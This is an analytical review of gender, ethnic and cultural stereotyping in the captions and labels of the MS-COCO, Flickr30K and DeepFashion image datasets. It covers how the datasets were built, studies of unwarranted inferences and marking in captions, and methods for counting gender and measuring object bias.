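# Gender and cultural stereotypes in captioning and fashion image datasets: MS-COCO, Flickr30K and DeepFashion

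## The three datasets and how gender and culture are labelled in them

One photograph in Flickr30K, a public collection of captioned pictures, shows a blond woman and a bald man facing each other indoors. One of the five people who captioned it described a worker getting a stern lecture from her boss. Van Miltenburg pointed out in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016) that nothing in the picture establishes which of them is the boss.

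Flickr30K, COCO and DeepFashion are public image datasets that researchers have used to train and test computer-vision models for about a decade. COCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context, often written MS-COCO) and Flickr30K contain everyday photographs with one-sentence captions written by paid online workers. DeepFashion contains photographs of clothes from shops and shoppers. Researchers who have examined the datasets report more men than women in the everyday photographs and far more women than men in the fashion ones. They also report that some captions rely on stereotypes and that the people and dress shown are heavily Western.

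A captioning model writes a sentence about an image. A retrieval model ranks the items in a collection by how well they match a query, which may be a sentence or another image. A classifier assigns a label from a fixed list to an image or a region of one.

### COCO

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted pictures of ordinary objects in ordinary surroundings. Web searches tend to return isolated objects instead, such as one large dog in the centre of the frame, so they took their photographs from Flickr, where amateurs upload and tag their own pictures. They searched for pairs of objects ("dog + car") or for an object together with one of 40 types of scene, and downloaded at most five photographs that the same person had taken within a short time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then removed the remaining pictures of posed and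 isolated objects, leaving 328,000 images. The searches specified objects and scenes but not what sort of person should appear, so the mix of people depends on who Flickr's users happened to photograph.

The list of objects in MS-COCO came partly from an earlier benchmark, partly from frequent English words for visible things, and partly from children aged four to eight, who named everything they could see around them. Lin and colleagues voted on 272 candidates and kept 91, of which the 2014 release covers 80. "Person" is a single category with no subdivisions. For each image, eight annotators marked which categories were present and eight marked every instance. One annotator then traced each object's outline, and three to five others checked it. The 2014 training and validation images contain nearly 270,000 outlined people, but annotators did not record at any stage whether a person was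 a man or a woman. The release also lacks outlines for hats, shoes and eyeglasses, which Lin and colleagues left out because there were too many of them, and this makes it less useful for studying dress.

Gender enters COCO through its captions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, showed each picture to five Mechanical Turk workers with rules for describing it. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without starting with "There is". They had to leave out unimportant details, proper names, anything a person might be saying, and anything that might have happened before or after. The rules don't mention guessing a stranger's job, family ties, ethnicity or gender, so a worker could follow them all and still write "a businessman and his secretary".

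The 2014 release of COCO has 82,783 training, 40,504 validation and 40,775 test images. The training and validation images have exactly five captions each, 616,435 in all. Only these captions are public, because Chen and colleagues kept the test captions private to stop developers from tuning models to them. They give the total number of captions as 1,026,459, but their subtotals add up to 1,036,459.

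The human captions are also used to score captioning models. When a developer submits a model's output to the COCO server, it returns scores such as BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many word sequences the output shares with the human captions. A model that has learned the annotators' habits, good and bad, will tend to score well.

### Flickr30K

Flickr30K is smaller and has more to do with people. Young, Lai and colleagues, in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, give its size as 31,783 images and 158,915 captions, again five per image. They built it by extending an earlier set, Flickr8K, with pictures of people in everyday activities and events. (Slightly different figures circulate. LIUM's *Multi30k Dataset* page, which describes an extension of Flickr30K into German and French, gives 31,014 images, the number that its training, development and test portions add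 up to.)

For Flickr8K, described in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) chose 8,092 photographs by hand from six Flickr groups, with names such as "strangers!", "Wild-Child (Kids in Action)" and "Dogs in Action". The pictures tend not to include famous people or places. Only workers in the United States who had passed a test of spelling, grammar and judgement could write the captions. The researchers reasoned that people who know nothing about the circumstances of a photograph can describe only what is in it. Captions people write for their own pictures usually supply what a viewer could not see, such as names, places and the occasion.

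The workers were also instructed not to speculate. In the test that Hodosh and colleagues set them, a good description makes no "unfounded assumptions" about what is going on. The guidelines give "The dog is angry because he is hungry" as an example of a bad caption because it is speculation, but all their examples of speculation concern animals. A separate guide, for the people who later judged whether captions fitted pictures, does deal with humans. It treats gender as a visible fact and counts calling a male guitar player a woman as a "moderate" error. For two adults out with a dog, it accepts "man and woman", "two people" and "couple", though "couple" can carry a guess about their relationship. Van Miltenburg called the assumption behind the captions untested, and the scolded worker is one of the counterexamples.

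The assumption matters because models learn to describe and search for images from these captions. Hodosh and colleagues treated the two tasks as one problem, using a function *f*(*i*, *s*) to score how well sentence *s* fits image *i*. Image search returns the image with the highest score for a given sentence, and image annotation returns the sentence with the highest score for a given image. A model learns *f* from pairs of images and captions, so a guess in a caption counts as a correct description.

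### DeepFashion

For *DeepFashion*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2016) downloaded 1,320,078 images of 391,482 items from two retail sites: Forever 21, which supplies its own pictures, and Mogujie, which has both shop pictures and customers' snapshots. They also collected 12,654 item names, such as "animal print dress", from the catalogues of several online retailers and searched Google Images for them, which produced another 1,273,150 pictures. About 800,000 images remained after they removed duplicates and annotators discarded unusable images.

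The labels came from the same search phrases. The nouns became 50 categories, such as dress or hoodie, and the 1,000 most frequent adjectives became attributes of texture, fabric, shape, part and style. Professional annotators gave each image at most one category. Checking 1,000 attributes by hand on every image was impractical, so Liu and colleagues matched them automatically against the text accompanying each image, and annotators then removed false matches. The vocabulary therefore comes from retailers and leaves out any garment those shops did not name.

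Few people use all 800,000 images at once. Liu and colleagues divided the material into benchmarks, and what holds for one of them may not hold for another:

- Category and attribute prediction, a classifier's task, has 63,720 images in the paper.
- In-shop retrieval asks whether two shop pictures show the same item, and it draws only on Forever 21. The paper gives 54,642 images of 11,735 items, while MMLab's *DeepFashion* download page lists 52,712 images of 7,982 items. (MMLab is the laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that distributes the dataset.)
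- Consumer-to-shop retrieval matches a shopper's photograph to the shop's own, and it draws only on Mogujie. The paper gives 251,361 pairs, and MMLab lists 195,540.

The women in the in-shop benchmark are therefore people whom one clothing chain photographed, and counting them is a poor way to learn about Mogujie's customers. MMLab has also added a benchmark for detecting landmarks (points such as a collar end or a hem) and, in 2017, one for generating fashion images. It describes the second as 78,979 captioned images from the in-shop benchmark, but lists only 52,712 images for the in-shop benchmark itself.

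Two later datasets reuse DeepFashion's photographs. *DeepFashion2* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) kept only the consumer-to-shop pairs and added images from the web, for a total of 491,000 images and 801,000 garments. It also merged the 50 categories into 13, because half of the old ones each covered less than 0.5 per cent of the images and annotators struggled to tell a cardigan from a coat. People are wearing 93 per cent of the garments, so this clothing dataset is also, in effect, a dataset of people. *Text2Human* (2022) created DeepFashion-MultiModal, which has 44,096 images with captions, by adding hand-made labels for clothes and body regions to high-resolution DeepFashion pictures.

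### Present uses

COCO remains a standard benchmark. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of methods for interpreting object detectors, ranks it among the most reputable datasets for detection, and *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies it to driving. COCO is also used in research on bias. In *BioPro*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used its validation images to tune a method that removes gendered words from a model's caption when the person's gender is unclear from the picture. *Multimodal Benchmarking and Recommendation of Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2025) uses captions from DeepFashion-MultiModal as prompts for image generators and compares the results. By the time of the survey *From Show to Tell* (2021), COCO had overtaken Flickr30K as a captioning benchmark.

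### Where the labels come from

None of the datasets' makers asked the people in the photographs how they identify, and in most cases this would have been nearly impossible because the pictures came from websites. Researchers study perceived gender, meaning the gender that an annotator or a model attributes to someone based on appearance. For COCO and Flickr30K, they usually infer it from the captions, labelling an image "man" or "woman" when its captions contain gendered words. For DeepFashion, they use the department in which a shop sold the item, or they hire annotators to re-examine the images. All of these methods tend to produce two categories, and they cannot show whether the attributed gender is correct.

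Labels taken from captions can also miss traits that are in the picture, which a small model in Chen and colleagues' paper helps to explain. Let *p* be the probability that an annotator uses a word when the thing it names is in the picture. "Elephant" has a high *p* and "bright" a low one. If annotators choose their words independently, at least one of five captions will contain the word with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. A word that half of all annotators would use therefore appears for 97 per cent of the pictures it fits, and a word that one in ten would use appears for only 41 per cent. The lack of a word in the captions is thus weak evidence that a trait is absent, especially if people seldom think the trait worth mentioning. The model also assumes that nobody uses a word unless the thing is there. That is reasonable for elephants, but a guessed occupation breaks the assumption, and so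 may a guessed gender when the figure is a distant skier in a helmet.

Culture is even harder to identify than gender. The datasets have no field for ethnicity, nationality or religion, so these too are recorded only when a caption writer or a shop mentions them. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015), which links phrases in the captions to regions of the pictures, reproduces a photograph of marchers with rainbow flags. One caption places the parade in "an Asian city" and another calls the marchers "Oriental people". The other three mention only people, youths, flags and a street, so whether the photograph counts as a picture of Asian people depends on which caption is used.

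### What "bias" refers to

In writing on these datasets, "bias" can mean that some people appear more often than others, that annotators describe comparable people differently, or that a model trained on the pictures and descriptions has learned either pattern. The distinction matters because adding photographs of women addresses the first problem but may do nothing for the second.

Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023), in *Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision*, measured gender balance in images that overlap with COCO. In Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 images that also belong to COCO and to another Flickr collection, 67.2 per cent of the people whom annotators had labelled "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl" were male. The figure was 52.3 per cent in ManyNames, a subset of 25,000 images, because its makers had capped the number of images for each type of object,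 which improved the gender balance as a side effect.

In ManyNames, about 36 people named each highlighted object or person. Harrison and colleagues compared how often people pictured playing sport were given sporting names, such as "surfer" or "tennis player", rather than plain "man" or "girl". Sporting names made up an average of 46.2 per cent of the answers for male players and 34.9 per cent for female players. A model trained on these names showed nearly the same gap on 89 test images, with 48.5 per cent for male players and 36.6 per cent for female players. The researchers found no sign that the model had widened the gap, though 89 images are too few to rule that out.

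The regression has gender as its only predictor, so part of the difference in naming could come from the pictures. For instance, women might more often be standing beside a surfboard than riding one. But the difference appeared in a dataset with almost equal numbers of men and women overall. Women made up only 30.2 per cent of the athletes, and adding more pictures of female athletes would correct that share. It would not by itself make annotators more likely to write "surfer", because each annotator was naming one person in one photograph.

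## What caption writers added to the pictures

Only one of the five captions for the blond woman and the bald man describes just what the picture shows. The other four writers added a story. One wrote the caption about the stern lecture. A second also described a boss criticizing the woman, and called her "hot". A third wrote about a manager discussing job performance with an employee, without saying which person was the manager. The fourth described the pair as employees of Sonic, an American fast-food chain, talking about work.

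Van Miltenburg distinguishes unwarranted inferences from linguistic bias in captions like these. An unwarranted inference is a statement that the picture alone cannot support, and a reader can spot it in a single caption, as with the boss. Linguistic bias, a term he takes from the researcher Camiel Beukeboom, is a systematic difference in wording that depends on a person's social group. Finding it requires comparing many captions. "Female surgeon," for example, may be accurate, and it is evidence of bias only if writers mention a surgeon's sex more often for women than for men.

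He found six kinds of unwarranted inference while paging through part of Flickr30K in a viewer he had written for the purpose:

- Activity: the man and woman above are discussing job performance.
- Ethnicity: dark-skinned people are "African-American", wherever the photographer took the picture, and people who look Asian are Chinese or Japanese.
- Event: people sitting in a gym are watching a game.
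- Goal: a man is fastening his climbing harness in order to have some fun.
- Relation: an adult near a child is its parent, small children are siblings, and a man and a woman are lovers.
- Status or occupation: a man in a workshop is a graphics designer.

The guess about the gym has little to do with gender or culture, but it comes from the same habit as the guess about the boss. Van Miltenburg looked for interesting cases and did not draw a sample, so his list doesn't show how common each kind is. Earlier researchers had complained that speculation makes captions inconsistent, but he worried that writers might share stereotypes so widely that their captions agree. A model trained on those captions would then learn, for instance, the stereotype that women are less suited to leadership.

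### Whose ethnicity writers mention

While browsing, van Miltenburg noticed that writers seemed to mention a baby's ethnicity only when the baby was black or Asian. This is marking: mentioning a trait only for people who differ from an assumed default. To check, he searched for captions in which "Asian", "white", "black", "African-American" or a word ending in "skinned" comes directly before "baby", and threw out two that were about white baby strollers. He then looked at all 697 images whose captions contain "baby" and sorted them by eye. Of these, 73 showed no baby and 18 fitted none of his three groups. The rest give these rates:

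| Babies shown | Images | Images with ethnicity mentioned | Share of images | Captions mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 504 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 of 2,520 |
| Asian | 66 | 3 | 4.5% | 9 of 330 |
| Black | 36 | 4 | 11.1% | 8 of 180 |

Per image, ethnicity came up about 11 times as often for black babies as for white ones, and between four and five times as often for Asian babies. (The nine captions in the Asian row include some that describe the mother, such as "An Asian woman holds a baby girl".)

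These comparisons rest on only twelve marked images. If ethnicity made no difference and the nine marked images of black and white babies were spread at random among all 540 images of those babies, four or more would fall among the 36 of black babies about once in 600 times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for that gap. For Asian babies the same calculation gives about one in 18, which is only suggestive. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of black babies' images that were marked runs from about 4 to 25 per cent.

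Van Miltenburg sorted the babies alone, judging by appearance and knowing what he expected to find. Moderate errors would not change the result much, since moving ten babies from the white group to the black group would still leave a rate of about 9 per cent, so I worry less about the sorting than about the search.

The count misses "Caucasian baby", "Chinese baby" and "black infant", and adding five overlooked images would double the rate for white babies. The 22 captions may come from fewer than 22 people. The count covers only babies and cannot show what the writers were thinking.

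Later work strengthens the evidence for this pattern. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched COCO's training captions for racial terms of all kinds. They estimate that writers used one for 0.03 per cent of people who appear white and 0.54 per cent of people who appear Black, 18 times as often. The estimate assumes that the training images were similar to the validation images, the only ones for which they had skin-colour labels. When a writer did call someone white, the same caption also mentioned a person of another race in 26.9 per cent of cases. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) reports the same habit among Dutch and German writers.

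Flickr photographs differ in clothing and setting as well as in the ethnicity of the people shown, so a caption writer might say "Asian" because of a costume or a street sign. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, removed these cues by using 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions, all in the same grey T-shirt against the same white background. They asked online workers in India and the United States to describe the content of each portrait in ten words or short phrases. American workers mentioned race, nationality or religion in 62 per cent of descriptions of Asian women and 58 per cent of those of Asian men, compared with 39 per cent for white men and 28 per cent for white women.

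Clothes and setting cannot explain that difference. The result is less clear for Black people. The American figures were 42 per cent for Black men and 40 per cent for Black women, barely above the figure for white men. With both countries combined, the difference from white people was statistically significant for Black men but not for Black women. Ten labels are a lot for a plain portrait, though, so workers may have resorted to traits that they would leave out of a one-sentence caption.

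### The range of words for people

For *Talking about other people*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) started from the phrases that Flickr30K Entities links to people in the pictures. The 19,634 different phrases were too many to sort by hand, so they took the 5,526 that end in a gendered noun such as "woman" or "boys". They reduced these to 3,401 by correcting typing errors and removing irrelevant words, then sorted them into 20 categories, leaving about a tenth unsorted.

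Some of the categories, such as hair, height and clothing, cover things a camera can record. Others are attractiveness, mood, religion, occupation and social group, with entries such as "Mormon", "unemployed", "middle class" and "extremely drunk". Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone could reasonably judge each category from a picture. They add that agreement among writers is not proof, because people can consistently attribute a trait to someone who does not have it.

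The taxonomy shows the range of words writers use but not how often they use them, because a word that occurs once counts as much as "young". The method also selects only phrases that end in a gendered noun, which excludes "boss", "doctor" and "surfer", so it probably understates how much writers say about work and status.

Caption writers also reveal their expectations when they mention something that is missing. In *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016), van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott found words such as "not", "no" and "without" in 0.56 per cent of Flickr30K captions and 0.54 per cent of COCO captions. About a third of the Flickr30K cases concern people without shirts, which a writer would hardly mention unless wearing one were the norm. Usually only one of an image's five writers used a negation, so it is a personal choice. Two of the researchers sorted the Flickr30K sentences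 by type and agreed on 77 per cent of them, which gives a rough indication of how reliable one person's coding is.

### Gender that the picture does not show

A COCO photograph shows a distant snowboarder whose face is hidden. Two caption writers called the person a woman, two a man or a guy, and one a snowboarder. In her master's thesis, *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava (2019) looked for such contradictions in the training images of COCO's 2017 release. She considered images in which every caption describes one person, using exactly one word from her lists of male, female and neutral terms. In 615 of these images, at least one writer used a male word and at least one used a female word.

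Contradictions between captions reveal only some of the guesses, because writers can also make the same guess. For a blurred figure doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, three writers wrote "man" and two wrote "person". For someone curled up asleep under a blanket, three wrote "woman" or "girl" and two wrote "child". Bhargava had the impression that writers assume a man more often than a woman, but she did not count such cases because someone would have to decide whether the gender is visible in each picture.

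Bhargava found an imbalance in how captions of the same image contradicted each other on gender. In 77 images, four writers used a female word and one used a male word, while the reverse happened in 47. All five writers used female words for 3,012 images and male words for 5,058. There were therefore about 26 lone male words for every thousand images that all five called female, and 9 lone female words for every thousand that all five called male. Bhargava concludes that writers mistake women for men more often than men for women. This assumes that the majority of four was right, which is plausible but not certain when the person is small in the picture or wearing a wetsuit.

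Caption writers also differed in how often they used neutral words for men and women. In images where four writers used words for the same gender and the fifth either agreed or used a neutral word, the fifth chose a neutral word for 39 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women. Captions that mention one man and one woman tend to put the man first. "Man and woman" and similar phrases occur 3,153 times, against 385 for the opposite order. English idiom may account for much of this difference.

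The difference in neutral words fits the gap Harrison and colleagues found in how people named athletes. They selected 1,776 images where people's answers included at least one sporting name and at least one of "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". After they dropped images where people disagreed about gender, 527 female and 1,219 male players remained. For example, 16 people called one woman "woman" and 14 called her "surfer", while 24 called one man "surfer" and 6 called him "man".

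The gap between male and female players is about 11 percentage points, or about 12 standard errors if each photograph counts as one observation, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the selection of photographs may have distorted the size of the gap. Photographs were excluded if everyone used a gender-neutral word such as "surfer", and if most of those photographs show men, the true gap is wider.

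Harrison and colleagues interpret the result to mean that people do not think of female athletes as athletes. People may instead notice the sport equally for men and women but find a woman's gender more worth reporting. Since each person gave only one name, the data are consistent with both explanations.

### Reporting bias

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) uses "reporting bias" to mean the gap between what is in a picture and what people mention. Writers describe a yellow scooter as yellow but seldom mention that a banana is yellow, because most bananas are. They also report unusual details too readily, as in "male nurse", an example cited in *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, 2018).

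Researchers can measure the gap in COCO because other annotators had already marked the objects in each image. Misra and colleagues compared these marks with the captions for 73 kinds of object. Captions mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared in the pictures. Many of the unmentioned objects were small, but context also mattered. A writer might mention a fence that separates a bear from a person but leave out one at a soccer match.

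Their model splits the probability that a writer uses a word into two parts. Let *v* be the probability that the thing is in the picture, *r*₁ the probability that a writer mentions it if it is there, and *r*₀ the probability that a writer mentions it if it is not. Then

*P*(mentioned) = *r*₁ × *v* + *r*₀ × (1 − *v*)

Marking is a difference in *r*₁. Writers mention a white baby's race far less often than a black baby's, though both are equally visible. A writer who calls a stranger the boss has no way of knowing whether he is, even if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, it belongs to *r*₀.

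Misra and colleagues trained a network to estimate all these quantities from COCO's images and captions. Its mean average precision in predicting which of 1,000 common words people would use rose from 34.0 to 36.3 out of 100. When they estimated *r*₁ and *r*₀ without reference to the image, it reached only 34.3. What writers leave out therefore depends on the scene, and collecting more captions from similar writers would not correct the omissions. The method also does not solve the problem of the boss, because if writers nearly always guess in the same direction, a model that learns only from their captions has little evidence that they were guessing.

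Misra and colleagues did not study ethnicity or gender. Van Miltenburg and colleagues applied the idea to people in their comparison of three languages, proposing that writers treat white as the default because most people in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany are white. They call this a hypothesis and offer two others. Writers may be responding to traditional dress that is meant to signal membership of a group. Workers who fear that a vague caption will be rejected may also mention skin colour because they find nothing else to say about a dull picture. The uniform portraits rule out dress as the whole explanation, but they do not rule out the pressure to find something to write.

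Caption writers probably also guess because they lack information. Van Miltenburg (2020), in *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, points out that workers see a picture without its context and aren't told what the description is for. It is hard to describe a scene without interpreting it, and interpreting it often means filling in what is missing.

### Whether to remove such language

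In 2016 van Miltenburg argued against simply deleting biased language, because edited captions would be less representative of how people describe pictures and because knowledge of stereotypes can help a system understand what people mean. For example, someone who says "baseball player" is probably talking about a man. He wanted developers to acknowledge that the captions mix facts with stereotypes, and to build models that represent what is visible separately from what the writer adds. He accepted that a system that writes captions, rather than interprets them, might need to suppress the stereotypes.

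That exception covers much of what people use COCO and Flickr30K for. A model's score depends on how similar its captions are to the human ones, so a model that wrote "two people are facing each other" could score lower for not mentioning a boss. By 2020, van Miltenburg considered the captions an unreliable basis for evaluation because of the guesses in them, and called for detailed guidelines and automatic checks.

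Van Miltenburg's *How do image description systems describe people?* (2020) found some of the same patterns in the output of nine systems trained on COCO. Three used words about attractiveness, almost exclusively for women and children. Two mentioned hair colour, only for women, and one mentioned ethnicity, only for Asian people.

The case for keeping captions because they are representative is weakest when they are abusive. Zhao and colleagues found 1,691 instances of profanity in COCO's training captions, including racial slurs and sexist and homophobic language. They searched with a word list, which cannot distinguish insults from innocent uses of the same words. They recommend removing captions that contain slurs or other offensive content, and giving future annotators explicit instructions, such as not to label gender or add racial descriptors. Bhargava prefers neutral words where the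 picture does not show a person's gender, and trained a captioning model on gender-neutral text.

General instructions have often failed to keep assumptions out of descriptions. Flickr30K's writers, for example, already had a rule against unfounded assumptions. When Otterbacher and colleagues asked people to describe the content of a portrait, at least 80 per cent of the descriptions included a guess about gender, age or origin, and about half included a judgement, a personality trait or an emotion.

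Specific instructions may do better. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) gave people COCO images with the instructions from two newer datasets, and got two to three times as many statements about number and position as COCO's own instructions produced. They also found that far larger collections of captions still leave out what people seldom say. They studied counting, position, time and negation, but did not test whether instructions reduce guesses about people.

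A ban on mentioning gender and race would also disadvantage blind people, who rely on written descriptions of images. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which blind and low-vision users wanted to know the gender, race and appearance of people in pictures on social networks. In other research, users preferred concrete visual details, except where identity was central to the picture. Facebook's automatic descriptions omitted gender, and in 2020 Google stopped returning "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service on the grounds that appearance does not establish gender. But Facebook kept "beard" and "jewelry" in its vocabulary, leaving listeners to guess a person's gender from such details.

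## Counting men, women, skin tones and objects in COCO

Most researchers who count the men and women in COCO use a program that assigns each image a gender label by searching its captions for gendered words. Studies differ in which words they search for and how they treat images with conflicting captions.

### Three rules for reading gender off captions

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, used the shortest list. They looked only for "man" and "woman", labelled an image if any caption contained one of the two, and removed images whose captions contained both. (Jieyu Zhao led this study. Dora Zhao led the 2021 study of racial terms in COCO's captions.)

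Tang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, added plurals, "girl" and "boy", and family words such as "sister" and "husband". They discarded images whose captions contain words for both genders and kept only images that show one person. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, set no limit on the number of people per image and used a longer list that includes "lady", "father" and pronouns such as "he" and "her". They call an image undefined if its captions contain words for both genders or for neither.

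Suppose five people had captioned a picture of one child on a skateboard like this:

1. A boy rides a skateboard down a ramp.
2. A skateboarder in a helmet does a trick.
3. A person on a skateboard at a park.
4. A young skater balances on her board.
5. A kid on a skateboard outdoors.

The table shows the label under each rule, first for these captions and then after small changes.

| Captions | 2017 rule | 2021 rule | 2023 rule |
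|---|---|---|---|
| As written | none | man | undefined |
| "boy" becomes "man" | man | man | undefined |
| "her board" becomes "the board" | none | man | man |
| Both changes, and a bystander whom nobody mentions | man | removed | man |

The 2017 rule misses the word "boy", and the 2021 rule misses the pronoun that contradicts it. These gaps matter because "man" and "woman" make up only a little over 60 per cent of the gendered words in COCO's captions, according to Tang and colleagues, and none of the three lists includes "guy".

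### How many images show men and women

Smith and colleagues applied their rule to the 118,287 training images of COCO's 2017 release. They labelled 30,541 images male (25.8 per cent) and 11,781 female (10.0 per cent), and left 75,965 undefined (64.2 per cent). That is 2.6 male images for every female one. Tang and colleagues put the ratio at about three to one.

Many of the undefined images show no people, or only tiny ones. In COCO's 2014 validation set, for example, only 39 per cent of images contain a person big enough for Dora Zhao and colleagues to ask annotators about gender. The undefined group also includes images of men and women together, images that all five writers described in neutral words, images where the writers disagreed about a person's gender, and images whose captions contain misspelled or unlisted words. The figure of 2.6 is therefore a ratio of images whose captions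 mention only one gender, not a ratio of people, and it leaves out images of men and women together.

To check their labels, Tang and colleagues had three evaluators look at 200 images labelled "women" and 200 labelled "men". The evaluators could also answer that both genders were present or that they could not tell. The majority agreed with 92 per cent of the labels for women and 95 per cent of those for men. With 200 images each, the three-point difference could easily be chance. Most of the errors were in images where the person's gender is hard to see. In one, two caption writers had written "man" for a masked figure on a snowy slope, but the evaluators judged the gender impossible to determine.

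These percentages measure precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct. They don't show how many men and women the rule missed, and they apply only to pictures that show only one person.

### The bias score

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues wanted to know which objects appear with which gender. Let *c*(*o*, *g*) be the number of images that contain object *o* and carry gender label *g*. The bias score is the share of the object's gendered occurrences that go to one gender:

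*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *g*′), where the sum runs over both genders *g*′.

If skateboards appeared in 180 images labelled "man" and 20 labelled "woman", the score for men would be 180 / 200 = 0.9. A score of 0.5 means equal numbers, and 0.67 means about twice as many images labelled "man" as "woman".

They dropped objects that rarely appear with people, which left 66 of COCO's 80. Of these, 86.6 per cent lean towards men, with an average score of 0.65. (The count may be off by one, since 58 out of 67 gives 86.6 per cent but no whole number out of 66 does.) For 37.9 per cent of the objects, the score for men is at least 0.7, so at least that share is skewed by more than two to one. Tennis rackets, snowboards and boats lean towards men, and knives, forks and spoons towards women. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues also used the score to measure bias amplification, which is how much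 more skewed a model's outputs are than its training data.

### The general surplus of men

These figures combine the surplus of men in COCO as a whole with any special connection between an object and a gender. If an object were scattered at random over the images that Smith and colleagues labelled, its score for men would be 0.72, because 72 per cent of those images are male. An object with the average score of 0.65 therefore appears with slightly fewer men than it would by chance. (The average can fall below the overall share because it gives each kind of object equal weight, however many images contain it.) The finding that nearly nine in ten objects lean towards men is thus mostly a result of the general surplus.

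Smith and colleagues separated the two. They replaced gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, used a language model to convert the captions into vectors, and sorted the images into 20 groups with similar captions. For each group, they subtracted the share of male images in the whole dataset from the share in the group. The last column below adds these differences to the overall 72 per cent.

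| Group | Difference from overall male share (points) | Approximate male share |
|---|---|---|
| Skateboarding | +27.9 | nearly 100% |
| Baseball and soccer | +24.0 | 96% |
| Formal attire | +19.7 | 92% |
| Surfing | +10.1 | 82% |
| Tennis | −6.0 | 66% |
| Kitchen | −16.2 | 56% |
| Street scenes, often with umbrellas | −30.7 | 41% |

(The sum for skateboarding comes to just over 100 per cent, so the overall share they subtracted must have been slightly below 72, and the last column is a little too high.)

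Tennis rackets have a male-leaning bias score, but tennis pictures contain more women than expected from COCO's overall mix of people. Even the kitchen group has more male than female images. Of the 20 groups, only street scenes appear to have a female majority.

Deleting male images at random until the totals for men and women were equal would divide every group's ratio of men to women by 2.6. Tennis would drop to about 43 per cent male, but baseball and soccer would still be about 91 per cent male.

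Sabir and Padró (2023), in *Women Wearing Lipstick*, calculated the bias score from captions that seven models generated for COCO test images. The score for men ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 with skateboards and from 0.47 to 0.58 with kitchens. Sabir and Padró conclude that only some objects have a strong gender bias. However, men accounted for 66 to 69 per cent of all the gendered captions from these models, so women appear in the kitchen captions well above their overall rate, even though the kitchen scores are close to a neutral 0.5.

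### Scenes, size and distance

Object counts don't show where people are or how prominently they appear. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) built *REVISE*, a tool that searches image datasets for such patterns. For COCO, they took gender from the 2017 caption labels and skin tone from Dora Zhao's annotations, and used a neural network to sort the images into 16 scene types.

Women appeared more often indoors, in shopping and dining scenes, and with furniture, appliances and accessories. Men appeared more often on sports fields and in water or snow, and with vehicles and sports equipment. Men also filled about 27 per cent of the image on average, compared with 14 per cent for women, and were closer to the centre. Wang and colleagues treat size and position as signs of who the picture is about. However, a caption label applies to the whole image rather than to a particular figure, so these measurements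 are accurate only when the label matches the figure measured.

People with darker skin tended to appear smaller and further from the centre of the image. They were more often in outdoor transport scenes, with buses and motorcycles, while lighter-skinned people were more often in homes and hotels, with beds and couches. Location may explain part of this. In the United States, 92.7 per cent of the images of darker-skinned people come from urban areas, against 84.4 per cent for lighter-skinned people. Worldwide, 85.5 per cent of the images of lighter-skinned people come from North America and Europe, against 58.2 per cent for darker-skinned people.

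The tool also checks for gender labels that the picture may not justify. Wang and colleagues judged a person's gender unlikely to be identifiable if the figure covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or if face-detection software found no face. Of the COCO images with such a person, 77 per cent had a male label, which they interpret as a habit of writing "man" when in doubt. This is weak evidence for the habit, because male labels make up 72 per cent of Smith and colleagues' total anyway, and a person seen from behind can be plainly a man or a woman even if the software finds no face.

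A person and an object can share a picture without having anything to do with each other. To estimate whether they interact, Wang and colleagues divide the distance between their centres by the square root of the product of their areas:

distance = (distance between centres) / √(area of person × area of object)

The division corrects for camera distance, since things look smaller and closer together from far away. Wang and colleagues report results for this measure from OpenImages, another large collection, not from COCO. Men and women in OpenImages appear with organs (the musical instrument) about equally often, but the men are closer to them. Judging from the pictures, this seems to be because the men tend to be playing, while the women are often just in the same room.

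They tested the measure on 443 examples from a third dataset, after judging by eye whether each person was using the object. Distance gave the right answer for 67 per cent of balls and tables and 88 per cent of guitars. They chose each object's cut-off on the same examples, so accuracy on new pictures would probably be lower.

### Gender and skin tone labelled by hand

Dora Zhao and colleagues had people label the pictures instead of relying on captions. From the 2014 validation set they selected everyone whose bounding box covered at least 5,500 pixels, which gave 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each person's gender as male or female, and skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They could answer "unsure" to either question. To screen out careless workers, the researchers mixed five pictures with known answers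 into every batch of 50, and accepted a batch only if the worker got those five right.

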